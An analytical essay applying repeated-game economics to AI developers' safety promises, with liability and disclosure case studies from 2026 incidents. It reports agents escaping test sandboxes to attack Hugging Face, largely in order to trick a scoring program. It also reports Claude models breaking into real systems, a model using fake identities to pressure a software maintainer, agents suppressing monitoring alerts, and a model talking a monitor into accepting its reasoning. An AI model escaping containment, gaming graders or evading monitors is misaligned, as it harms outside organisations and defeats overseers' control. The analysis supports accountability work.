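v = (1−δ) + δ(1 − pr)v.

If it breaks its promise once and then behaves, it earns 1 + g today, but the chance of a bad signal is now q. That is worth

(1−δ)(1+g) + δ(1 − qr)v.

The developer keeps its promise when the first expression is at least as large as the second. After cancelling what they share, this leaves

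δr(q−p)v ≥ (1−δ)g.

The left side is the future loss that a breach adds on average, and the right side is what the breach gains today. An honest developer also pays whenever the audience leaves, so the best rule makes r just large enough for the two sides to be equal. Then δrv = (1−δ)g/(q−p). Putting this into the first equation gives (1−δ)v = (1−δ) − p(1−δ)g/(q−p), and dividing by 1−δ gives

v = 1 − gp/(q−p) = 1 − g/(LR−1).

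Since r is a probability, it cannot be more than 1. Setting r = 1 in the condition above gives the lowest discount factor at which the rule works:

δ ≥ g/(g + (q−p)v).

The formula for v also follows from a shorter argument. A breach raises the probability of a bad signal by q−p, so a bad signal must reduce the developer's payoff by g/(q−p) to cancel the gain g from a breach. An honest developer gets a bad signal with probability p, so it loses an average of p·g/(q−p) = g/(LR−1) per period.

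The next table shows three cases with the illustrative values g = 0.5 and p = 0.1. Costs and losses are in units of one period's trusted business.

| Detection rate q | LR | Cost a bad signal must carry | Average loss to an honest developer, per period | Sustained value v | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 12.5 | 1.25 | none | none |

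With a detection rate of 0.5, the noise reduces an honest developer's value by an eighth. At δ = 0.9 the audience could enforce the promise by withdrawing trust for two periods after every bad signal. Since an honest developer gets a bad signal about once in ten trusted periods, it would have the audience's trust for ten of every twelve periods.

A detection rate of 0.2 is much worse. At δ = 0.95 the audience would have to withhold its trust for 15 periods each time, and an honest developer would be trusted only 40 per cent of the time.

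With a detection rate of 0.14, the promise is unenforceable. An honest developer would lose 1.25 per period to undeserved punishments, more than the 1 it earns. Harsher punishment does not help, because it falls on honest developers nearly as often as on dishonest ones. In general, an honest developer's payoff after punishments, v, is positive only if the likelihood ratio of the bad signal, LR, is greater than 1 + g, where g is the gain from cheating. Here that threshold is 1.5.

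The same arithmetic, with g = 0.5 and the rough values given earlier for the four classes of promise, gives a v of 0.99 for publishing a launch-day report, 0.875 for promises whose breaches show up as incidents, 0.75 for those that only insiders can check, and 0.25 for those open to dispute. Promises that only insiders can check have a fairly high v, but enforcing them requires developers to be patient, with a δ of at least 0.94. A leak is three times as likely after a breach, so few honest developers suffer from one. But a breach raises the chance of a leak only from 2 per cent to 6, so an impatient developer would take the risk.

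Deterring a breach worth nine periods of trusted business would require a signal with a likelihood ratio (LR) above 10. Only the launch-day report has an LR that high. At those values, no threat based on incidents, leaks or experts' accusations would deter a developer from a breach it believed would win the race.

### Why patience does not remove the loss

Under perfect monitoring, a patient enough developer earns the full value of 1. When the signal is noisy, more patience does not raise v, because δ does not appear in its formula.

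When q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the audience must permanently abandon the developer after 16 per cent of bad signals, and an honest developer keeps the audience's trust for 63 periods on average. At δ = 0.99 the threat of abandonment is a stronger deterrent, so the audience needs to carry it out after only 1.4 per cent of bad signals, and trust lasts about 690 periods on average. But the developer also cares about a future that is ten times as long, so it loses about ten times as much when trust ends. The two changes cancel exactly, and v is 0.875 in both cases.

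An audience that never forgave would do worse as the developer became more patient. If the first bad signal ended trust forever, an honest developer would earn 0.53 at δ = 0.9 and 0.09 at δ = 0.99. A bad signal is bound to arrive eventually, even if the developer is honest, and a more patient developer gives more weight to the long period without trust that follows.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) found in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that greater patience (a lower interest rate), shorter periods and faster reports are equivalent under perfect monitoring but must be treated separately under imperfect monitoring. This distinction matters for how often developers should report.

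### Reacting only to the worst news

So far we have assumed that the public signal is either good or bad. Real signals vary by degree, and this gives a more patient developer some advantage after all.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti studied cartels of this kind in 1986. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010) quotes David Pearce's 1992 summary of their result. After each period, the firms should either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one, choosing the worst only after the prices that most strongly suggest cheating. Punishing a wider range of prices more gently is usually less efficient, because the wider range distinguishes good conduct from bad less well.

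Suppose the incidents in the q = 0.5 case are either severe or minor. A careful developer has a severe incident in 1 period out of 100 and a careless one in 15 out of 100, so LR is 15 for severe incidents. It is just under 4 for minor ones. An audience that reacts to all incidents alike sustains a v of 0.875, while one that reacts only to severe incidents sustains 0.964. However, the developer must then lose 3.6 periods of business for each severe incident instead of 1.25, and needs a δ of at least 0.79 instead of 0.59.

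This is an argument for an audience that overlooks many minor lapses. Careful companies also miss deadlines by a few days, as Anthropic did with its evaluations in 2024, so punishing such lapses would mostly hurt honest developers. But the argument depends on the audience being ready to punish severely when something serious happens, and a customer with years of software built on one model may not be.

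### Cleverer use of the same evidence

An audience could also wait for more evidence before punishing. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players run a continuous statistical test of whether the others are behaving as agreed, and punish permanently once the evidence is strong enough. The paper compares this to anti-doping authorities, which track an athlete's blood and other markers over years instead of relying on one sample. It proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that the folk theorem allows. This seems to contradict the formula, in which a loss remains however patient the players are.

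The assumptions made by Capitaine and colleagues explain this. In their game everyone sees each player's actual moves, and only the probabilities behind those moves are hidden, so the evidence always concerns a particular player. They also let players disregard very unlikely histories. And the version of their test that limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player works only against a player who deviates in the same way in every period. A developer with a long clean record can skip one safety test, knowing that a single bad signal will not be enough to trigger punishment. A second version, which tests the record in batches, handles this kind of opportunism but no longer limits false punishments over the whole relationship. Accumulating evidence probably works well against a developer that is careless all the time, but poorly against one that cuts a corner once before an important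 launch.

Partners can sometimes earn more if they occasionally cheat at random. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two partners whose numbers match the middle row of the table above. Each would earn 2 if both always cooperated, but they can earn at most 1 each with ordinary strategies, however patient they are. If they sometimes cheat at random, they can earn about 1.04. Bad signals are very likely when both partners cheat at once, so a partner who occasionally cheats makes the other's cheating easier to detect. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) shows more generally that players can sometimes use the same signals better by also considering their own past actions, which the others cannot see.

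Random cheating of this sort does not help much with safety promises. The gain in the example is about 4 per cent, and Cavounidis and colleagues show that the strategy works only if the players know the discount factor precisely. Nobody, perhaps not even OpenAI, knows OpenAI's discount factor to two decimal places. Few people would also want developers to skip safety tests at random to make the public signal more informative.

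### Moving value instead of destroying it

When the two partners in that example get a bad signal, they cannot tell which of them caused it. They can punish the culprit only by punishing both, which destroys value. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show that the loss comes from this inability to identify the culprit. If signals reveal, even imperfectly, who deviated, the group can transfer value from the suspect to the others and destroy almost none of it. Sufficiently patient players can then come as close as they like to the full value.

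Their result requires that a breach by any player change the odds of some public signal, and that breaches by different players change the odds in different ways. The signals can be inaccurate as long as, over time, evidence against developer A looks different from evidence against developer B.

Wolitzky gives a simple scheme in which players can pay each other. In a version adapted to the running example, there are two developers, each with its own public signal. Whenever a developer's signal is bad, it pays its rival g/(q−p), and the audience permanently stops trusting any developer that refuses. A breach gains g today but raises the expected payment by g, so it brings no net gain. When both developers are honest, each pays as much on average as it receives, so both earn the full value of 1 in all three cases, including the one that was hopeless before. They must be patient enough to make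 the payments, which requires δ to be at least 0.56, 0.83 and 0.93 respectively. In the last case the payment would be 12.5 periods of earnings, which is more than most companies could pay.

Competing developers do not pay each other fines, but customers can have a similar effect by moving some of their business from a developer that has had an incident to a rival. This also gives each developer a reason to look for its rival's breaches and to exaggerate them.

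Even so, players who cannot pay each other fall slightly short of the full value. Levin explains that to earn the maximum on average, a player must earn it in every period. Its future payoffs must then be the same after good and bad signals, so it has no reason to behave. Unlike the loss in the formula, this shortfall shrinks as players become more patient.

Many signals about AI developers point to a particular developer. If a model comes out without a system card, the developer responsible is clear. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own testing, California sued only OpenAI over it, and alarmed customers could have moved to Anthropic or Google.

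Other signals don't identify the developer responsible. Investigators may be unable to tell whose model wrote a piece of malicious software, or whether a developer or a later user removed the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. People may also come to distrust AI companies in general.

Sometimes the signal identifies one developer but the response affects all of them. The stricter version of SB 53 that OpenAI asked for after its models attacked Hugging Face would also bind large developers that had no part in the attack. Similarly, when one company's conduct leads a talented graduate to work in a different field, the other developers lose a potential hire too.

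Collective punishment becomes less workable as the number of developers grows, because any one company's bad luck can set it off. With the illustrative incident rates used before (5 per cent for a careful developer, 25 for a careless one), LR is 5 and v is 0.875 when the audience judges each developer on its own record. If the audience instead reacts to any incident at any of five developers, it reacts in 23 per cent of periods even when all five are careful. If one becomes careless, this rises only to 39 per cent, so LR falls to 1.7 and v to 0.31. With seven developers, LR is below 1.5, and no collective threat can keep any of them careful, however patient they are.

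### Whether the audience will forgive

Punishment hurts both the audience and the developer, so both may prefer to start afresh. Noise strengthens this temptation, because in equilibrium everyone knows that the developer kept its promise despite the bad signal. But if the developer can count on forgiveness, a bad signal has no consequences for it, and it will break its promise from the beginning. Economists call this the problem of renegotiation.

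In *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti propose a standard for when a player can credibly object to a punishment. The player must be able to point to another self-enforcing agreement that never leaves anyone as badly off as the punishment does, whatever happens. A proposal to forgive the developer and return to the old arrangement does not meet this standard, because that arrangement kept the developer honest only by means of the same punishment.

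The standard was developed for symmetric games, but it is also useful in the running example. With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a trusted developer's future is worth 8.75 periods of business, and a bad signal must reduce that to about 7.4 to deter a breach. Any workable agreement must let the developer's prospects fall at least that far at some point, so the developer cannot reasonably object to a punishment of that size. It can reasonably object to losing the audience's trust forever, because a suspension of a period or two would have been enough. An honest developer's expected loss is the same either way, so the audience gives up nothing by choosing the short suspension.

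When incidents vary in severity, the possibility of forgiveness does lower v. Punishing only severe incidents sustained the higher value of 0.964, but a severe incident then has to cut the developer's prospects from 9.6 to 5.7. A developer could fairly reply that smaller punishments for all incidents would never take its prospects below 7.4. If the audience accepts this argument, v falls back to 0.875. The loss in this example is about 0.09, much smaller than the objection suggests.

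Forgiveness is also less likely to undermine enforcement when punishment moves value to somebody else. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) covers equilibria in which no player can gain without another losing, even during a punishment, so the players never all prefer to renegotiate. If a developer's customers have gone to its rival, the rival has no interest in sending them back, and the customers have little reason to hurry back if the rival's model is about as good.

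A government that considers restricting the whole industry is in a weaker position. It would lose tax revenue and useful products, and every developer, including those that had kept their promises, would ask it to relent because none would gain if it held firm. A developer that foresees this may reasonably expect to be forgiven, and the threat will then deter it less than the formula predicts.

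## Telling negligence from unavoidable failure after an incident

After a model causes harm, the audience has to decide whether a careful developer would have had the same incident. News of the incident rarely settles this. But investigators can examine the alerts, logs, staff decisions and dates, and some of what they find is much more likely if the developer was careless than if it was unlucky. An audience that uses this evidence can avoid punishing most careful developers and still deter careless ones.

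### Which facts are worth using

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) gives the general rule. It considers an owner who pays a manager but sees only the result of the manager's work, which depends on both effort and luck. It concludes that pay should also depend on any other evidence that adds to what the result reveals about the manager's effort. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The evidence need not be reliable, though weak evidence should count for less than strong evidence.

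Once the result x is known, a fact y is useless if P(y | x, careful) = P(y | x, careless), and worth using if the two probabilities differ. Basing pay on a useless fact is harmful because it only makes the manager's income depend more on luck.

Facts outside a manager's control can help an owner judge the manager's effort. If a shop has a bad year while the shop next door sells as much as ever, a slump in the town probably isn't the cause, and the owner has more reason to suspect the manager. Similarly, after an AI incident, the results of rival developers that run similar tests can help show whether the developer was negligent.

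### An ignored warning

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has an incident in one period out of ten and a careless one in one out of five. If the audience punishes every incident, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the audience can sustain a v of only 0.5, as calculated earlier.

Suppose that investigators check each incident for an ignored warning, meaning an earlier alert or complaint that reached the responsible staff but that they did not act on. They find one in 60 per cent of careless developers' incidents and in 10 per cent of careful developers' incidents. If the audience punishes only when investigators find an ignored warning, a careful developer is at risk of punishment with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per period and a careless one with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The likelihood ratio rises to 12 and v to about 0.95.

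This rule catches a careless developer 12 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for punishing every incident, but it works better because it almost never punishes a careful one. At δ = 0.95, the audience can withhold trust for 6 periods each time instead of 15, and a careful developer keeps the audience's trust 94 per cent of the time instead of 40.

The finding also changes how likely the audience should think carelessness was. If the audience put the chance at 10 per cent before the incident, the incident raises it to 18 per cent. Finding an ignored warning then raises it to 57 per cent, while investigating and finding none lowers it to 9 per cent.

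These results depend on the 60 and 10 per cent figures, either of which could be wrong. Large companies receive many alerts, and investigators who know the outcome can find one that seems to have predicted it. They might therefore report an "ignored warning" in 40 per cent of careful developers' incidents, instead of 10. A careless developer can also avoid ignoring warnings by not having the monitoring that would produce them, in which case investigators might find one in only 10 per cent of its incidents, instead of 60.

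| What the audience punishes | p | q | LR | v | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Incidents with an ignored warning | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| The same, when investigators judge with hindsight | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, when careless developers keep no monitoring | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The bottom row is the worst case, because only an extremely patient developer would be deterred. The remedy is to treat missing monitoring or logs as if the developer had ignored a warning. This is fair as long as careful developers do monitor and keep logs.

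### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face comes closest to the example. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August, with a timeline that starts well before the attack.

By 26 May, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) had reached the internet from an OpenAI research environment that should have kept them off it. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet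 again.

OpenAI's staff investigated each alert, and the agents got out the second time through a previously unknown flaw. That flaw could have caught out a careful developer, but such a developer would probably not have restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its own systems. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the agents had been communicating with each other, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". "Ignored" is a little harsh for warnings that staff looked into but underestimated, though I expect most investigators would count them as ignored.

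OpenAI also calculates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company already used such monitoring in July, mainly on its staff's coding tools and much less on research tests, so the lack of it on the hacking tests is harder to excuse.

The outside inquiry did not examine whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and why. The team found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was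 scored so that they could trick the scoring program.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists what the agreement with OpenAI excluded: how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, and whether OpenAI's investigation and repairs were adequate. The events of May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July were also out of scope. An audience can therefore learn a lot from METR about the agents, but it has only OpenAI's account of the decisions on 27 June and 7 July.

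Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the instructions the company gave the agents. Readers therefore can't check whether OpenAI told them to leave outside systems alone. Who alerted whom is also unclear. The California Attorney General writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, its own tool raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the attack the next day, after contacting Hugging Face, which had announced the attack on 16 July.

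### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were supposed to be in a sealed simulation, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have access after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

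Anthropic's files contained evidence of the incidents, but no alert had reached anyone there, so investigators would find no ignored warning in the strict sense. In all four test runs that hit one of the victims, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real system. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed until late July. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections before the tests, watching the logs live or reading them more thoroughly afterwards could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. These are ordinary precautions, and cheap compared with training a model. An audience would hold Anthropic responsible if it treated unread logs like an ignored warning, but not if it required an alert that somebody saw.

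In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that corrected its July account. Its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. It also withdrew its July explanation that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had leaned towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly.

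The second correction matters for judging whether Anthropic took enough care, because it means fixing the network connection would have removed only one of the causes. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a hacking test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It is hard to say whether a careful developer would have thought to run one. Anthropic's account is detailed and often unflattering, but it is a self-assessment, and METR's investigation, for which the company promised wide access, was still to come.

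Anthropic's experiments also show that logs can mislead the people or programs that read them. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review the models' reasoning after the fact missed the most worrying case. The model had argued persuasively that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted the argument.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests developers' models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, models took actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

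This time the internet access was deliberate, not a misconfiguration. AISI had allowed it so that the models could download tools, and writes that such settings were common practice in tests of frontier models. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring caught the activity after about three days, and AISI then stopped the test within an hour.

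AISI ran the test and the developers had trained the models, so anyone judging the incident also has to decide whose care is in question. Comparing the models helps, because all seven worked under roughly the same conditions. Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. AISI's open network made the incident possible, but the difference between models must come mostly from the models themselves. It may reflect Anthropic's training or simply ability, since a weaker model might not manage to set up fake identities.

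It is still partly unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

### What the dates and the safeguards reveal

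The three organisations took very different amounts of time to notice their incidents, but all of them went public quickly once they knew.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident began | 8 July | January (earliest of four) | 25 July |
| Tester recognised it | 20 July | 24 July for three, August for the fourth | 28 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July for three, September for the fourth | 4 August |

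OpenAI's one-day disclosure is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so a dishonest developer would probably have come forward too. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, and the incidents might well have stayed secret if Anthropic had said nothing.

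OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off the models' cyberattack filters to measure what the models could do. The California Attorney General emphasizes this in the case against OpenAI, but by Holmström's principle it should count for very little, since careful testers do it too. The number of agents involved made the attack on Hugging Face frightening, but it is also weak evidence of negligence because it reflects the scale of the test and the persistence of the models more than the care of the people in charge. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is far more informative about negligence.

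### What to punish

An audience or a court could apply any of three standards after an incident. Under strict liability, the developer is penalized for every incident, whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, it is penalized only if somebody shows that it was careless. A third standard would penalize it only for late or false disclosure.

Strict liability requires no inquiry into whether the developer was careful, so it works even if the developer kept poor logs or chose what investigators could see. It also discourages developers from running many dangerous tests, which a negligence standard barely does. A developer that takes every customary precaution but runs twice as many tests will have roughly twice as many incidents, and under negligence it is liable for none of them. The drawback, shown in the top row of the table, is that a careful developer loses half the value of being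 trusted.

That loss is smaller when the punishment is money paid to the victims, since their gain offsets it. So there is a good case for using strict liability to decide compensation, and a standard that separates negligence from bad luck to decide trust. Hugging Face's costs were the same whether OpenAI was careless or unlucky, but a customer deciding whether to leave OpenAI should care a lot about the difference.

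A negligence rule gives the best result in the model, but it requires investigators who can see inside the company and a standard of care to judge its conduct against. In a field this young, that standard is mostly whatever the leading organisations do. If AISI is right that open internet access was common practice, its choice looks careful by that standard, even though AISI itself later assessed it as unwise. The same choice made after July 2026 would look careless by either measure.

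Negligence liability also discourages candour. OpenAI's concession about early signals and AISI's about its outdated judgement help people learn from the incidents, but could equally be used to prove fault. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Companies will be slower to agree if the findings are used against them in lawsuits.

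In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR writes that it was aware its work might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers should probably treat the absence of criticism in such a report as slightly weaker evidence that the developer was careful than it would otherwise be.

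Punishing only late or false disclosure avoids much of this. Dates are easy to check, and a developer that reports promptly has nothing to fear from reporting. But it then has nothing to fear from carelessness either. In the running example, a developer that skipped its precautions in every period and promptly disclosed every incident would earn 1.5 per period and never pay for it. Fast disclosures also contain honest mistakes. Anthropic attributes its overconfident reading in July partly to its wish to disclose quickly, and an audience that punished such mistakes as falsehoods would get slower reports. (How long a developer should have is a question about detection lags.)

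### The price of disclosing

A simple model can quantify the worry that punishment discourages disclosure. Suppose only the developer knows about an incident, and outsiders would discover it with probability h if the developer hid it. If they did, the harshest punishment available to them would be to stop trusting the developer permanently.

With δ = 0.95 and the illustrative rule that punishes incidents with an ignored warning, the penalty must take away about 4.5 periods of business, and the developer's whole future is worth about 18. Disclosing is better than hiding only if 4.5 < 18h, so h must be above 25 per cent. If the audience punishes every incident, the penalty is 5 periods and the future is worth only 9.5, so h must be above 53 per cent. Treating honest developers harshly makes hiding more attractive because it increases the penalty for disclosing and leaves the developer with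 less to lose if it gets caught.

The audience can't solve this by reducing the penalty for developers that disclose. The penalty of 4.5 is the smallest one that makes care worthwhile, so with any reduction a developer would do better to be careless and always disclose. It does help to raise h by giving victims, staff or outside assessors better ways of noticing.

Under the negligence rule, a careful developer can usually disclose an incident without penalty, because nine out of ten incidents at careful developers involve no ignored warning. The incidents that stay hidden will tend to be those in which the developer ignored one. For an incident like Anthropic's, which the victims had not noticed, h might be well below 25 per cent, and a developer that had ignored a warning and behaved as the model predicts would not disclose it.

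### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit does not claim negligence, though much of its argument is about whether OpenAI took enough care. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and says that in the weeks before it OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. A state need not choose one standard of liability. Florida's June 2026 suit over harm to ChatGPT's users pleads negligence, gross negligence and strict liability together, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

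California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Attorney General says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

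OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organisations, according to a fuller statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

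The first part of this reply is an argument that p is high, meaning that careful developers have such incidents too. Some evidence supports it, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. But incidents could also be common because the whole industry is careless, so the comparison with rivals works only if at least some of them are known to be careful. The comparison also doesn't explain the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which were OpenAI's own.

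The suit could produce better evidence about those decisions than anyone has had so far. Parties to a civil case can usually demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and the defendant does not choose which dates the evidence covers. Even if California lost, a trial might establish whether the people who restarted the tests knew what their colleagues had seen in May.

Bonta wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, court orders to change OpenAI's practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court might count violations very differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and the orders and surrendered profits could cost far more.

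The effect on disclosure will depend on which conduct the court punishes. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's own October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report on supervision that OpenAI published a month later. If OpenAI loses because of statements like these, its rivals will have good reason to publish less, but if it is punished mainly for the incidents it kept to itself, they will have reason to publish more.

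## Detection lags and fast release cycles

So far we have assumed that the audience can respond in the period after a breach. In practice, months can pass before it can respond, and a developer gives less weight to a loss that is months away. The detection lag, L, is the time between a breach and the moment the audience can act on it. The more heavily the developer discounts the future, the shorter this lag must be for a promise to remain enforceable.

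### How late a certain signal can come

Suppose that the audience is sure to discover every breach, but only L periods after it begins, and then withdraws trust for good. A developer that breaks its promise will go on breaking it until then, because the later breaches cost it nothing extra. It earns 1 + g in each of L periods and 0 afterwards, while a developer that keeps its promise earns 1 in every period. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

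(1+g)(1 − δᴸ) ≤ 1, which rearranges to δᴸ ≥ g/(1+g).

If the audience detects a breach L periods after it occurs, the earlier threshold applies with δᴸ in place of δ. In the running example, with an illustrative breach gain of 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is still met at lags of up to ten periods.

For calendar time it is easier to use a yearly discount rate, ρ. A payoff that is t years away then has weight e^(−ρt), and the condition becomes

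L ≤ ln((1+g)/g)/ρ.

With g = 0.5, this is ln(3)/ρ, or about 1.1/ρ years. The table gives the longest tolerable lag for the same illustrative breach gains as before.

| Breach gain g | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 13 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 8 months | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 17 months | 3.5 months | 5 weeks |
| 9 | 6 months | 5 weeks | 13 days |

The first column roughly reflects how an ordinary patient company might think. Such a company would keep a promise even if breaking it offered a 50 per cent gain and the company expected to go undetected for five years. At ρ = 3, it would break the same promise if it expected to go undetected for five months.

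Some breaches happen only once, such as releasing a model before its tests are finished. Let G be the one-time gain, measured in years of trusted business. When the audience finds out, the developer loses future business worth e^(−ρL)/ρ at the time of the breach, so the promise holds if G is no larger than this loss. At ρ = 1, a breach that gains half a year of business is deterred if the audience finds out within about eight months. At ρ = 3, no detection is fast enough to deter it, because the developer values its whole future at four months of business.

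Delay also weakens fines. To deter the same breach, a fine that arrives after L years must be e^(ρL) times as large as an immediate one. If a court imposes the fine two years after the breach, it must be about 7 times as large at ρ = 1 and about 400 times as large at ρ = 3. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a judgment will take longer.

### What raises the discount rate

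Interest alone would put ρ at perhaps 0.1. If the relationship with the audience ends at a constant yearly rate, ρ is the sum of that rate and the interest rate.

The belief that a decisive lead is near could add the most to a developer's ρ. If a developer sees an even chance that within a year no one will be able to punish it, its ρ rises by 0.69. For this belief alone to bring ρ to 1, the developer would have to put the chance at 63 per cent, and to bring it to 3, at 95 per cent. That last figure is an extreme view of how soon the game will end, but it could matter even if the developer holds it only in the months before a launch that it expects to be decisive. Impatience also raises ρ. A company that must raise money by the spring to survive will not care much about its reputation in the autumn.

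Fast release cycles raise ρ in a different way. Customers and journalists tend to lose interest in how a developer tested a model once a newer model has replaced it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Suppose that the audience punishes a breach only while the model concerned is current, and that developers replace models at an average rate of μ per year. The breach then pays g until the audience discovers it or the model is replaced, and the punishment also stops at replacement. Working through the same comparison gives

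e^(−(ρ+μ)L) ≥ g/(1+g),

so the replacement rate adds directly to the discount rate. A very patient developer that replaces its models every four months on average has μ = 3, and the audience must catch it as quickly as it would have to catch a developer with ρ = 3.

The calculation is simpler if every model has the same fixed life and the developer does not discount at all. With g = 0.5, the developer gains half a month's business for each month a breach goes undetected and loses a whole month's business for each month of punishment. To deter a breach, the audience must therefore detect it before two thirds of the model's life has passed, which is 40 days for a model that stays current for two months.

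The audience can't change what a developer believes about a decisive lead, but it can eliminate μ by holding the developer as responsible for a breach on an old model as for one on the current model. The audience has to make some effort to remember old breaches, because a developer whose new model has a good safety record will say, often truthfully, that the old problem no longer exists.

### A lead built in secret

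When rival developers police each other, a lag does more than postpone the punishment, because the cheat can use the time to get ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Meanwhile a safety threshold, standing for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed s between 0 and 1. (The paper's symbol for this speed is g, which here means the breach gain.)

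There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly rate of disaster is λ, which may increase with the distance above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's grows, with α larger than β. The firms can either race or "pace", which means developing together at speed s and running no risk.

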